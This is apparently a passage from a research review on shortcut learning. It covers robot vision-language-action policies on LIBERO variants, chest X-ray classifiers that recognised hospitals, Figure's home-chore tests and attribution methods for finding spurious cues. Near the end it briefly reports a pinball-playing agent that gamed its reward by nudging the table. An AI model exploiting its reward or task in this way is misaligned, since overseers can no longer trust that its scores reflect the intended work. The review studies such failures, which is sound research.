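In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept LIBERO's scenes but gave the robot new instructions that it could carry out there. Their benchmark, LIBERO-CF, has 50 such tasks. They counted how often a policy completed the requested task and how often it completed the one it had learned in that scene. They also ran the policies on the original LIBERO tasks with no instruction. The table gives average success rates as percentages.

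| Policy | New instruction: requested task | New instruction: scene's training task | Original LIBERO, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4 | 78.6 | 69.1 |
| π0 | 9.6 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| π0.5 | 13.2 | 60.9 | 51.7 |

A lack of skill at the new task would not explain why a policy completed the old one instead. The researchers then removed the object used in the training task from some of the scenes. Average success on the new tasks rose from 20% to 40%, and the gripper touched the requested object in 64.4% of trials, up from 39.0%. The familiar object had evidently been drawing the arm away from tasks that the policies could sometimes perform.

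When Fang and colleagues gave the models no instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 98.2% of the time on Object but only 10.0% on Goal, and π0.5 succeeded 56.6% of the time on Object and 10.2% on Goal. Lian and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a VLA without instructions. Fei and colleagues ran a similar test on OpenVLA-OFT and report a large decline only on Long, but Fang and colleagues measured 85.0% success there.

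A blank instruction is unfamiliar to a policy trained with instructions and may disrupt it, so a low score without instructions does not prove that the policy normally uses them well. This disruption could partly explain why π0 scored only 26.8% on Object without instructions.

To counter the scene's influence, Fang and colleagues compute the action twice and exaggerate the difference that the instruction makes. If $a_0$ is the action without the instruction and $a_\ell$ the action with it, the robot performs

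$$a=a_0+\omega\,(a_\ell-a_0)$$

Setting $\omega=1$ gives the policy's ordinary action. Suppose the arm would move 4 cm left towards the familiar object without an instruction, and 1 cm left with one. At $\omega=1.5$, the movement is $4+1.5\times(1-4)=-0.5$, so the arm moves 0.5 cm right. A larger $\omega$ strengthens the instruction's influence but eventually makes the movements less accurate.

This method, called Counterfactual Action Guidance, raised π0.5's success on the new tasks from 13.2% to 16.8%. Using a separately trained vision-only policy to compute $a_0$ raised success to 21.7%, though π0.5 still completed the scene's old task in 36.2% of trials. In tests on a real robot arm, the version with the separate policy raised success by an average of 17.2 percentage points. The training data for these tests reproduced the usual imbalance, with 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene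 and at most one of each alternative.

### When the instruction overrides the scene

An instruction can also be the cue for a shortcut. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) tested six VLAs on LIBERO's Object tasks and recorded where the gripper first closed. When the target swapped places with another object, five of the six policies almost always went to the target's old position. The sixth, π0.5, usually did too, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 trials.

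The arm could have gone to the old place because of how the scene looked or because of the object's name. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same and asked for a different object. For example, the policy might have learned to pick up soup in a scene where the instruction now asks for butter. A policy that relies on the scene will go to the soup's place. One that relies on the name will go to where the butter was when it was the target in training, and one that locates the butter in the image will go to where it is now.

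OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the scene's usual place. π0, its variant π0-FAST and, in most trials, π0.5 went to the place associated with the requested object. Both groups had learned a shortcut, but only the second changed its destination when the instruction changed. An ordinary success rate would count both behaviors as failures to find the object.

The researchers then examined whether π0.5 represented the moved object's location. In a transformer, attention determines how much each piece of the input draws on the others. Even after the object had moved, attention from its name to the image patches showing it was 6.4 times the image average. In π0, it stayed near the average. High attention does not prove that the policy uses the information, so the researchers also blocked connections inside the network.

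Information from the instruction can reach π0.5's action expert directly or through the image patches. For this test, Zhang and colleagues used a stricter count that excluded cases where the moved object stood in another task's usual place, which reduced the number of successful reaches from 42 to 29.

| Condition | Moved object reached, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| No connection blocked | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
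| Direct route blocked | 64 |

π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials when the direct route was blocked and the object was in its original place. The policy can therefore locate objects from their names, and this ability influences the arm's movement. But the direct route steers the arm towards the old place and often overrides the name-based route. In familiar scenes both routes lead to the same place, so training does little to favour one over the other.

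Their correction strengthens one route and weakens the other. As π0.5 refines random numbers into a movement, each pass predicts a direction of change $v$. The researchers repeat the prediction with each route blocked to measure the contribution of the image route, $v_g$, and of the direct route, $v_d$. They then use

$$\tilde v=v+5v_g-v_d$$

On the Object suite with moved objects, Pathway-Separated Guidance raised the share of trials in which the gripper first closed on the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and the success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. In the milk task, π0.5 never reached the carton without the method and reached it in 46 of 50 trials with it. Because the method involves no training, the necessary skill must already have been present, so inability cannot explain all the original failures.

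The intervention did not help with every object. For the barbecue sauce, attention hardly favoured the right object, and neither strengthening the image route nor weakening the direct one improved the results. A policy can therefore make the same wrong movement either because it has not located the object or because something else overrides the location it has found.

The guidance method of Fang and colleagues can make this second shortcut worse, because it amplifies every effect of the instruction, including the tendency to reach for the object's old position. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to π0.5, the arm reached a moved can of soup in 5 of 50 trials, down from 21. The gripper mostly closed on the butter, which was now where the soup had been.

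### Which shortcut occurs when

LIBERO's Object data allow two shortcuts. Each scene is paired with only one task, so a policy can select its movement from the scene alone. Each requested object also has a usual place, so the policy can select the movement from the object's name alone. When several tasks share a scene, as in the Goal suite, a policy has to use the instruction, but it can still use the words to recall a place instead of locating the object.

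The data do not determine which shortcut a policy will learn, since all six policies learned the LIBERO tasks but still split into two groups. The three that followed the name share a vision-language backbone and had extensive robot pretraining. Even before it was fine-tuned on LIBERO, π0.5 differed from the other two in how well its attention followed a moved object. Nobody has isolated which part of the architecture or pretraining caused the split.

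π0.5 seems to belong to both groups. Fang and colleagues found that it usually performed the scene's old task, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it mostly went to the requested object's usual place. The choice of instructions may explain some of the difference. Many of those in LIBERO-CF name objects that were only part of the background in training, or that did not appear at all. The policy then has no stored place to go to, and may fall back on the task it associates with the scene. If so, one policy can hold both shortcuts, and the input determines which of them controls the arm.

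### Asking for one task and scoring another

The scores of zero that LIBERO-PRO reports when the task is changed are much weaker evidence than they appear. *RoboDuo* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that the official leaderboard takes the instruction from the name of the task file, which still describes the original task, while the simulator checks for the altered goal. For example, the policy might be told to pick up a bottle and fail because it did not pick up a bowl. A policy that followed every instruction perfectly would therefore score close to zero.

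When Wang and colleagues gave π0.5 the instruction that matched the goal, it averaged 30.3% on the altered tasks. A version also trained on a fifth suite, LIBERO-90, averaged 42.9%. Over three suites, Zhang and colleagues measured 29.6% for π0.5 and 24.7% for π0, which had scored zero on the leaderboard. These scores are far below those on the original tasks, so the policies often fail to follow new instructions, but the claim that they can never follow them was a result of how the tasks were scored.

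The objection does not apply to the tests with moved objects, where the instruction and the goal stay the same. It also does not affect the findings of Fang and colleagues, because they scored policies on the requested tasks. However, scores with moved objects vary a good deal between evaluations. On the Spatial suite, Zhou and colleagues report 20% for π0.5, Zhang and colleagues 45.2%, and Wang and colleagues 63.6%. The checkpoints, software and evaluation details may all have differed.

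A success rate of zero can also hide partly correct behaviour. On the same suite, SmolVLA never completed a task with moved objects, but its gripper closed on the requested bowl first in 88.8% of trials. To identify a shortcut, researchers need to record where the arm goes as well as whether the task succeeds.

### Higher scores in 2026

A policy trained without demonstrations has since done better on both of the hardest changes. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, trained Qwen3.8-27B, a general model that reasons in text, by reinforcement learning on LIBERO. At each step, the model receives the camera images, reasons about the task and outputs the gripper's next position. It is rewarded only if it completes the task.

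It succeeded 74.4% of the time on the original tasks, compared with 96.9% for π0.5. It scored 57.4% on LIBERO-PRO's different tasks, for which Tang and colleagues give π0.5 a score of 0.75%. They took the 0.75% figure from the published LIBERO-PRO results, so the flawed prompting affects it. The table shows their results alongside those from the later evaluations of π0.5, averaged over the suites each group tested.

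| Policy and evaluation | Different task (%) | Moved objects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, Zhou and colleagues | 0.75 | 20.8 |
| π0.5, Zhang and colleagues (without Long) | 29.6 | 31.7 |
| π0.5, Wang and colleagues | 30.3 | 33.8 |
| π0.5 also trained on LIBERO-90, Wang and colleagues | 42.9 | 44.3 |
| Reasoning model, Tang and colleagues | 57.4 | 57.5 |

With matching instructions, the reasoning model's lead on different tasks shrinks from 57 percentage points to between 14 and 28, which is still substantial. The model lost only about 17 points when either the task or the positions changed. A policy that only repeated what it did in each training scene could not have performed this well.

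Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning about the task, rather than imitating demonstrations, may explain the difference, but their comparison changes both at once, along with the model's size and what it can output. Reducing the amount of reasoning lowered success on the original LIBERO tasks from 74.4% to 21.9%. The model therefore needs to reason to act well, but this doesn't show whether reasoning also protects it from shortcuts. It takes about four seconds to reason before each move, even on very fast hardware.

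Wang and colleagues improved results without changing the policy. In their system, a second model writes a program that runs the policy on the task, checks the result and, if necessary, has another policy finish the remaining steps. This raised π0.5's average success rate over LIBERO-PRO's moved objects and different tasks from 32.05% to 39.33%. π0.5 keeps whatever shortcuts it had, so a system's higher success rate is not evidence that its parts have learned more general rules.

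On LIBERO-Plus, *ΔWAM* (2026) reports a total score of 87.8% for a policy that also learns to predict how the camera image will change. Its training gives extra weight to changes that depend on the robot's own actions. The table compares it with π0.5 and shows OpenVLA-OFT before and after Fei and colleagues fine-tuned it on altered scenes. This version of OpenVLA-OFT was trained on all four suites together, so its scores differ slightly from those above.

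| Change | π0.5 | ΔWAM | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT after training on altered scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera viewpoint | 75.4 | 60.9 | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 77.5 | 96.2 | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 85.6 | 91.2 | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Lighting | 96.9 | 86.8 | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| Background texture | 94.6 | 94.1 | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Image noise | 89.7 | 96.4 | 78.6 | 89.3 |
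| Object layout | 85.7 | 58.4 | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| Reported total | 85.7 | 87.8 | 67.9 | 79.5 |

ΔWAM's total does not seem to fit its scores by type, which average 83.4%. The total pools all the trials, so types with more variants count for more. But weighting the types to closely reproduce the totals of π0.5 and most of the other policies gives ΔWAM about 83%, slightly below π0.5. ΔWAM's scores by type are more informative than its rank, because they show that it does very well with a new starting pose but worse than π0.5 when the camera or the objects move.

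*ΔWAM* also lists a second evaluation of π0 on LIBERO-Plus, in which success under changes of viewpoint was 61.0%, compared with 13.8% in the first. As with LIBERO-PRO, differences between two evaluations of the same model can be larger than differences between models.

### Removing a shortcut or widening the training set

Training on altered scenes raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate with new viewpoints from 55.6% to 92.8%. The training used more than 20,000 successful rollouts generated by the same automated procedure as the test variants, so the retrained policy faced a smaller distribution shift than the original policy had. As with LIBERO itself, a test that resembles the training data cannot show whether the policy has learned a general rule.

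It is also debatable whether the original failure involved a shortcut. LIBERO's external camera normally stays in one place, so the viewpoint cannot be correlated with the task. But the fixed camera makes an object's position in the image a reliable cue for where the arm has to go. A policy can learn to convert image position directly into a target for the arm, and this rule will fail when the camera moves.

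Training with many viewpoints makes that rule unreliable, which favors policies that compute the object's position relative to the robot. A policy might instead learn a separate conversion for each range of viewpoints, which would also score well on variants from the same generator. Researchers could distinguish the two by leaving a range of viewpoints out of the training data and testing on it. A policy that had learned the general relation should perform almost as well there, whereas one with separate conversions should fail as it did before retraining.

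The improvement was also uneven. Success rose only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose, and from 68.7% to 77.6% with a new layout. If retraining had taught the policy a general way to relate the gripper to its target, we would expect more improvement with a new starting pose.

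## Evidence from hospitals and unfamiliar homes

Altered benchmarks contain only the changes that researchers thought to make. When researchers test a model in a hospital or home that contributed no training data, many things change at once, including some that nobody anticipated. Such tests are closer to how people use models, and they have exposed shortcuts that ordinary test scores did not reveal, but researchers don't control which cues change.

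### A pneumonia detector that recognised the hospital

For image models, some of the best evidence comes from chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained CNNs on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and used the Indiana images only for testing. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a CNN gives a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

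| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on their combined test images but much less on either hospital alone. The reason is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from NIH. Recognising the hospital therefore helps to rank a Mount Sinai image above an NIH image, but it can't help to rank two images from the same place. If $p$ is the share of pneumonia images that came from Mount Sinai, and $n$ the same share for the other images, a rule that looks only at the hospital has

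$$\text{AUC}=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p-n)$$

Here $p$ is about 0.92 and $n$ about 0.20, which gives 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule.

Another network, trained to identify the hospital an image came from, was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Metal tokens that technicians place at the edge of the image helped, but cropping them out would not have removed the cue, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

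A network could also tell, without error, whether a portable X-ray came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. The researchers discovered only afterwards that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Training a network for a single hospital would not have removed this cue.

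A network may be able to identify a patient's hospital without using that information to diagnose pneumonia. To test whether networks do use it, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with equal numbers of patients from NIH and Mount Sinai. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC on Indiana |
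|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an image's hospital of origin predicted pneumonia, the higher the networks scored on new images from the same two hospitals, but their scores on images from Indiana did not improve. It is less certain whether the shortcut lowered their scores in Indiana, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia and the margins of error are wide.

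The original comparisons are harder to interpret. Three of five showed a significant drop at a new site, but the networks trained on a single hospital did about as well in Indiana as at their own hospitals. Mount Sinai's positive labels also included X-rays where the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, so part of a drop could reflect a different definition of the disease. The network trained on both hospitals scored highest in Indiana despite the evidence that it used the hospital as a cue, so a model can rely on a shortcut and still outperform others at a new site. It may also have learned more about pneumonia from its larger training set.

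### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any systematic difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee's *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) reproduced this practice with 408 positive images, gathered from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 negative ones from NIH. The network did well on new images from the same collections but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region in Spain. Performance also fell sharply when a network was trained on the Spanish images and tested on the first set, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region.

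Simpler networks generalised no better, so model size did not explain the drop. Images in publications might show unusually clear cases, which could also have explained it, but the drop remained when the researchers restricted the Spanish positives to those where a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

DeGrave and colleagues then planted false cues in the images. X-rays carry a letter or token marking the left or right side of the body, and the style of this marker differed between the collections. When the researchers swapped the markers of a positive and a negative image, the network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's odds by more, and none lowered the positive image's odds as much. Moving a patient's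 shoulders to the top corners of the picture, where they tended to appear in the positive images, also raised the odds.

Some cues stay useful at a new hospital. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in similar ways in both datasets, and networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. A detector that relied on such cues could pass an external test. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease. Their measurements support this for the half of the performance that disappeared at new hospitals, but they did not measure how much of the remaining half came from cues that happened to transfer. They also found that a network trained to make negative images look positive changed the opacity of the lungs, so real signs of disease were available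 to learn.

*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, a follow-up from 2023, examined the datasets instead of the detectors. The researchers trained networks to detect specific differences between positive and negative images. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Careful curation therefore seems to help, although those three collections may still contain shortcuts that the researchers didn't test for.

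Performance can also fall without a change of institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 network with an AUC of 0.76 on one set of patients scored 0.67 on another from the same institution. The second set extended almost a year later, so the patients or the disease may have changed, and the drop alone does not show that the network used a shortcut. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) describes shortcut learning as a major reason for the lack of clinically viable COVID-19 models, and says that the problem affects other diseases and architectures and that more data does not necessarily solve it. This is a judgement about earlier research and does not measure how newer models behave.

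### Housework in 30 unfamiliar homes

In September 2026, the company Figure tested humanoid robots in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that were not in their training data. The robots' model, Helix 2.5, was first trained on Index, a large collection of recordings of people's everyday behaviour. Figure then fine-tuned it separately for each of three chores, using data from other places. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), wrote that the robots worked "without any new training", which meant that they had no further training for these homes after being trained on the chores.

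According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure fixed the scoring criteria in advance and kept the scorers from knowing which policy they were watching. For each chore, it used the same saved version of the policy in every home. An AI model, and then people, confirmed that the toys, towels and bedding had not appeared in the fine-tuning data. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task, and as a failure if a person had to intervene for safety.

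For comparison, Figure trained a second set of policies with the same architecture, settings and fine-tuning data, but starting from random weights. The counts below come from Figure's chart, as reproduced in PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum.

| Chore | What counts as success | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
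| Folding towels | Four towels folded and in a basket | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying a living room | All 13 to 15 toys in a basket | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | Pillows and duvet at the top of the bed, duvet smooth | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All three | | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text gives the overall score without pretraining as 9%, but the counts work out at 8.3%.

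Pretraining clearly made a large difference, but whole-task scores exaggerate how much it improved the handling of each object. Suppose the robot must collect 14 toys and succeeds with each one independently with probability $q$. It then completes the task with probability $q^{14}$. A task success rate of 40% corresponds to $q=0.94$, and a rate of 5% to $q=0.81$. The policy without pretraining may therefore have picked up most of the toys in most unfamiliar rooms, even though it rarely completed the whole task.

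### The case for broad data

Figure's *Introducing Index* has a section headed "Generalization is a Data Problem", and there is a good argument for this view. Across thousands of rooms, details such as the basket's position no longer predict the right movement well, so a policy has to use a cue that still does, such as the towel's position. Experiments with planted shortcuts support this, since varied positions and shared viewpoints reduced reliance on the planted cue.

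The results in the 30 homes fit this argument. People scattered the toys anew for each trial and dropped the towels without controlling how they landed. A policy that replayed stored movements, or went to where objects had been in training, could hardly have collected 14 toys. No chore in the test made up more than 1.90% of Index, so the pretraining was not mainly practice for the test. Infobae also reports that Helix 2.5 matched an earlier policy's success rate on the same task with half as much fine-tuning data, even though the earlier policy had trained in the place where Figure tested it. When a fold went wrong, the robot could step back, change its stance or walk around the bed to correct it, which requires responding to the current scene.

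*π0.5*, a 2025 paper from Physical Intelligence, the company behind the π series of VLAs, reports similar evidence from a different mix of data. Robots using the model cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in entirely new homes. The researchers trained the model on data from several kinds of robot and material from the web, and it learned to locate objects and predict the next step of a chore as well as to move. They found that transfer from these other sources was essential for generalisation.

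In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues also trained the successor model on recordings of people, failed attempts and data generated by earlier policies. They report that the 2026 model follows open-ended instructions in unseen kitchens and bedrooms. It also folded a T-shirt using a robot for which they had no laundry data, about as well as expert operators did the first time they controlled it. A rule tied to one robot's joint readings or camera positions would probably have failed on the new robot.

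π0.7 also receives more than a single instruction. Its prompt can describe the current step, state how fast and how well to work, and include pictures of what the cameras should see shortly afterwards. This could make the prompt harder to ignore. Xu and colleagues showed that ignoring an instruction costs little when the scene almost determines it. A kitchen may make "put the plate away" easy to guess, but it does not determine the speed of a particular demonstration or the exact view a few seconds later. Ai and colleagues report that the pictures improved how well the model followed language, although this does not establish that they did so by weakening a shortcut.

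More varied pretraining may also help a policy learn from recordings of people. Physical Intelligence found that a model with little or no robot pretraining produced very different activations for human and robot examples, and that these activations became more alike as the pretraining data grew larger and more varied. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from two-dimensional plots, which can distort distances between activations.

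Broader training data weaken a shortcut only if they break the link between the cue and the answer. Adding a second hospital gave the pneumonia networks a new cue because the two hospitals had different rates of disease, and the advantage from that cue disappeared when the rates were equal. Broad pretraining also does not protect a policy from narrow fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on LIBERO, π0.5 usually reached for a moved object's old position, even though the original model could work in new homes. Developers may therefore need variety in the fine-tuning data too.

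### What a new home leaves open

Figure's comparison isolates the effect of pretraining on Index, but that pretraining could have improved skills such as grip, balance, object recognition and recovery from mistakes. Any of these improvements would raise the success rate without changing which cues the policy relied on. The comparison also does not separate the variety of the data from its quantity, because one policy was pretrained on Index and the other had no pretraining data. A better test of the broad-data view would compare two policies pretrained on the same number of hours, one with recordings from many homes and the other from a few.

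According to Infobae, Figure varied the quantity of data separately by training four models on increasingly large parts of Index. It predicted the loss of the model trained on the most data from the losses of the other three, with an error equal to 0.54% of the variation in loss across the whole range. But that loss measures how well a model predicts held-out actions, and De Haan and colleagues found that a policy can improve on this measure by copying its previous action, yet act worse. A falling loss is therefore weak evidence that shortcuts are disappearing.

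It is also unclear how much performance the robots lost in unfamiliar homes. The X-ray researchers tested the same network on familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, but the published results for Helix 2.5 give no success rate for the same policies in homes they had trained in. The comparison with the earlier policy suggests that the loss was small on one task, though the two policies differed in their pretraining as well as in where they worked. Without a score from familiar homes, we can't tell whether the failures in the other 44% of trials came from shortcuts, weak skills or the time limits of one minute per toy and three per towel.

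The companies also chose what to test. Figure picked demanding chores that combine walking, seeing and using both hands, but it used a separate policy for each one. No policy had to choose between chores in the same room, a situation in which the LIBERO tests found that policies often follow the scene rather than the instruction. If the toys were the only loose objects, a policy that put every small object into the basket would also have succeeded. π0.7 does take instructions, but for some new tasks, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer, a person first coached it step by step, so its success depended partly on the coach or on a second model trained on the coaching. Epoch AI, a research organisation, warned in a 2026 review that most demonstrations still show robots fine-tuned for specific tasks and settings, and that nobody should assume the robots can handle others unless developers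 have shown it.

Some shortcuts would go undetected even if a policy succeeded in every home, as those based on patients' positions did in the COVID-19 tests. For example, the head of a bed usually stands against a wall, so a policy could use the wall to decide where the pillows go and make beds correctly in almost any home. The mistake would appear only when someone moved the bed to the middle of the room or pushed its foot against the wall.

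## Tools that find the image content a model relies on

If a robot puts the pillows at the wrong end of a bed, the mistake alone doesn't show whether it followed the wall, the lighting or something else. An attribution map can narrow the possibilities by scoring how much each region of an image influenced the model's output. The scores are usually displayed as a heat map over the image. Researchers have used these maps to find shortcuts in image classifiers, and have since adapted them to game-playing agents and VLAs.

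### Gradients and masks

In training, gradients measure how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The same calculation can measure how a small change in each pixel $x_i$ would alter the model's score $S$ for an answer. These gradients, $\partial S/\partial x_i$, form the simplest attribution map.

They can miss a cue whose effect has levelled off. Suppose the score rises with the brightness of a spot up to 1 and then stays flat, so that $S=\min(x,1)$, and the spot has a brightness of 2. Darkening it slightly would change nothing, so the gradient is zero, even though the score would be 0 without the spot. A method called integrated gradients therefore averages the gradient along a path from a baseline image $\bar x$, such as a black one, to the actual image:

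$$E_i=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial S\big(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The spot's score rises only over the first half of the path, so the average gradient is 0.5. Multiplying by the brightness of 2 gives 1, which is the spot's whole effect. This research also often uses GradCAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). GradCAM uses the gradients at a CNN's last convolutional layer, which gives a coarser map. LRP passes the output score back through the network, dividing it among the units at each layer according to how much each contributed.

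Masking requires no access to the model's internals. The researcher covers part of the image, runs the model again and records the change in output on a map of the image. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph a score of 0.90 for "horse". The score falls to 0.85 with the horse covered, 0.88 with the meadow covered, and 0.30 with a photographer's tag in the corner covered. The map then shows 0.05 for the horse, 0.02 for the meadow and 0.60 for the tag. Covering one region at a time can miss a cue that appears twice, because the remaining copy keeps the score high. Some methods therefore hide many random combinations of regions and average the results.

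### A photographer's tag

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a real classifier that behaved much like this one. The paper compares a pretrained neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small image patches. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognised horses well in the test set. LRP maps for the network highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag.

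When the researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, the older classifier's "horse" score fell considerably, while the network's barely changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". This error, which the map had led them to expect, confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag.

Looking through maps one at a time takes too long for a large dataset, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It computes a map for every picture of a category, shrinks the maps to the same small size and groups similar ones with a method called spectral clustering. Large gaps between the eigenvalues that this method computes indicate how many distinct groups there are. A person then needs to inspect only a few groups. For the older classifier's horse pictures, SpRAy found four:

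- the horse and its rider;
- the tag in upright pictures;
- the tag in wide pictures;
- hurdles and other surroundings of horse riding.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound on horses. The researchers had padded the pictures to make them square, and in pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue. The network used this border to recognise aeroplanes, and changing the padding strongly affected its output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected maps for all 20 categories by hand.

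Pictures with the tag fell into two groups, probably because the tag's place in the shrunken map depended on the picture's format. SpRAy groups pictures by where the parts that influenced the model are, so it may miss a cue that appears in a different place each time.

### Searching all of ImageNet

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, grouped activations instead of maps. For each ImageNet category, the researchers took the weighted activations that the network's last layer adds up to get the category's score. They used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these varied most across the category's training pictures. Each direction $l$ contributes an amount $\alpha_l$ to the score for category $k$:

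$$f_k(x)=\sum_l \alpha_l^{(k)}(x)+\text{constant}$$

In the hummingbird category, one direction corresponded to bird feeders, which were fully visible in 15% of the training pictures. To see what a direction responds to, the researchers started from a plain grey image and adjusted its pixels to increase $\alpha_l$. If the resulting image shows a feeder without a bird, and the network confidently labels it a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to produce that label. This method works only with a network trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading pixel changes, because with an ordinary network the adjustments produce meaningless noise.

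One person examined ten directions for each category by looking at the generated image, the five training images with the largest $\alpha_l$, and their GradCAM maps. This took about 45 seconds per category and 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, there remained 322 spurious cues in 233 of the 1,000 categories.

To confirm these cues, Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that contained a cue but not its object. They ranked the 9 million pictures in OpenImages by $\alpha_l$ and added some from Flickr. Four networks, three of them ordinary classifiers, labelled feeders without birds as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They also labelled bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, although ImageNet has a category for bees. The researchers selected pictures that all four networks got wrong, so the examples show that a cue alone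 can produce the wrong label, but not how often it does.

One comparison of models used 75 pictures for each of 100 cues, all showing the cue but not the category. It measured the probability that a model gives a real picture of the category a higher score than a picture showing only the cue. This probability is 1 for a model that always scores the real picture higher.

| Model | Training data | Score | Score after removing the cue's contribution |
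|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used in the search | ImageNet | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Larger ImageNet, then ImageNet | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| EVA-G CLIP | Larger mixed collection | 0.919 | 0.925 |

The researchers chose pictures that misled at least two of four reference networks. The ResNet-50 in the first row was one of the four, so its low score partly reflects this selection. The larger version of ImageNet has separate categories for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, which may explain part of its advantage.

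The last column shows whether the directions influence the answer. When the researchers deleted the positive contributions of the spurious directions, the first network relied less on the cues and lost only 0.6 points of ordinary accuracy. The other models improved much less, possibly because the researchers had to find matching directions in them and the match was poor, or because the cue also affected the score in other ways.

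### What an agent sees in CoinRun

Attribution can also expose unexpected strategies in agents. Lapuschkin and colleagues noticed that attribution maps for an agent playing a pinball video game did not highlight the flippers. The agent had learned to score indefinitely by nudging the table, which would end the turn on most real machines.

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined an agent trained on CoinRun, the game in which the coin always lies at the end of the level. They applied integrated gradients to a hidden layer instead of the pixels, to measure how the layer's activations affected the critic's estimate of success. They then combined the layer's units into a few learned features and labelled each one by looking at the parts of game images that activated it most. Some features responded to coins, some to enemies and some to buzzsaws, which the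 agent must avoid.

This helped explain errors. The critic's estimate once jumped from 95% to 98% because it falsely detected a coin in a curved yellow-brown shape in the background. At another moment it fell from 94% to 85% because it falsely detected a buzzsaw where the agent itself was crouching against a mottled background.

To check the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the next layer's weights so that it ignored the buzzsaw feature. The share of levels in which the agent died on a buzzsaw rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed, so the feature helped the agent avoid buzzsaws. When they instead made the buzzsaws invisible to the unedited agent, it died on them in 32.20% of levels. The edit increased buzzsaw deaths only about two fifths as much, so the agent must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

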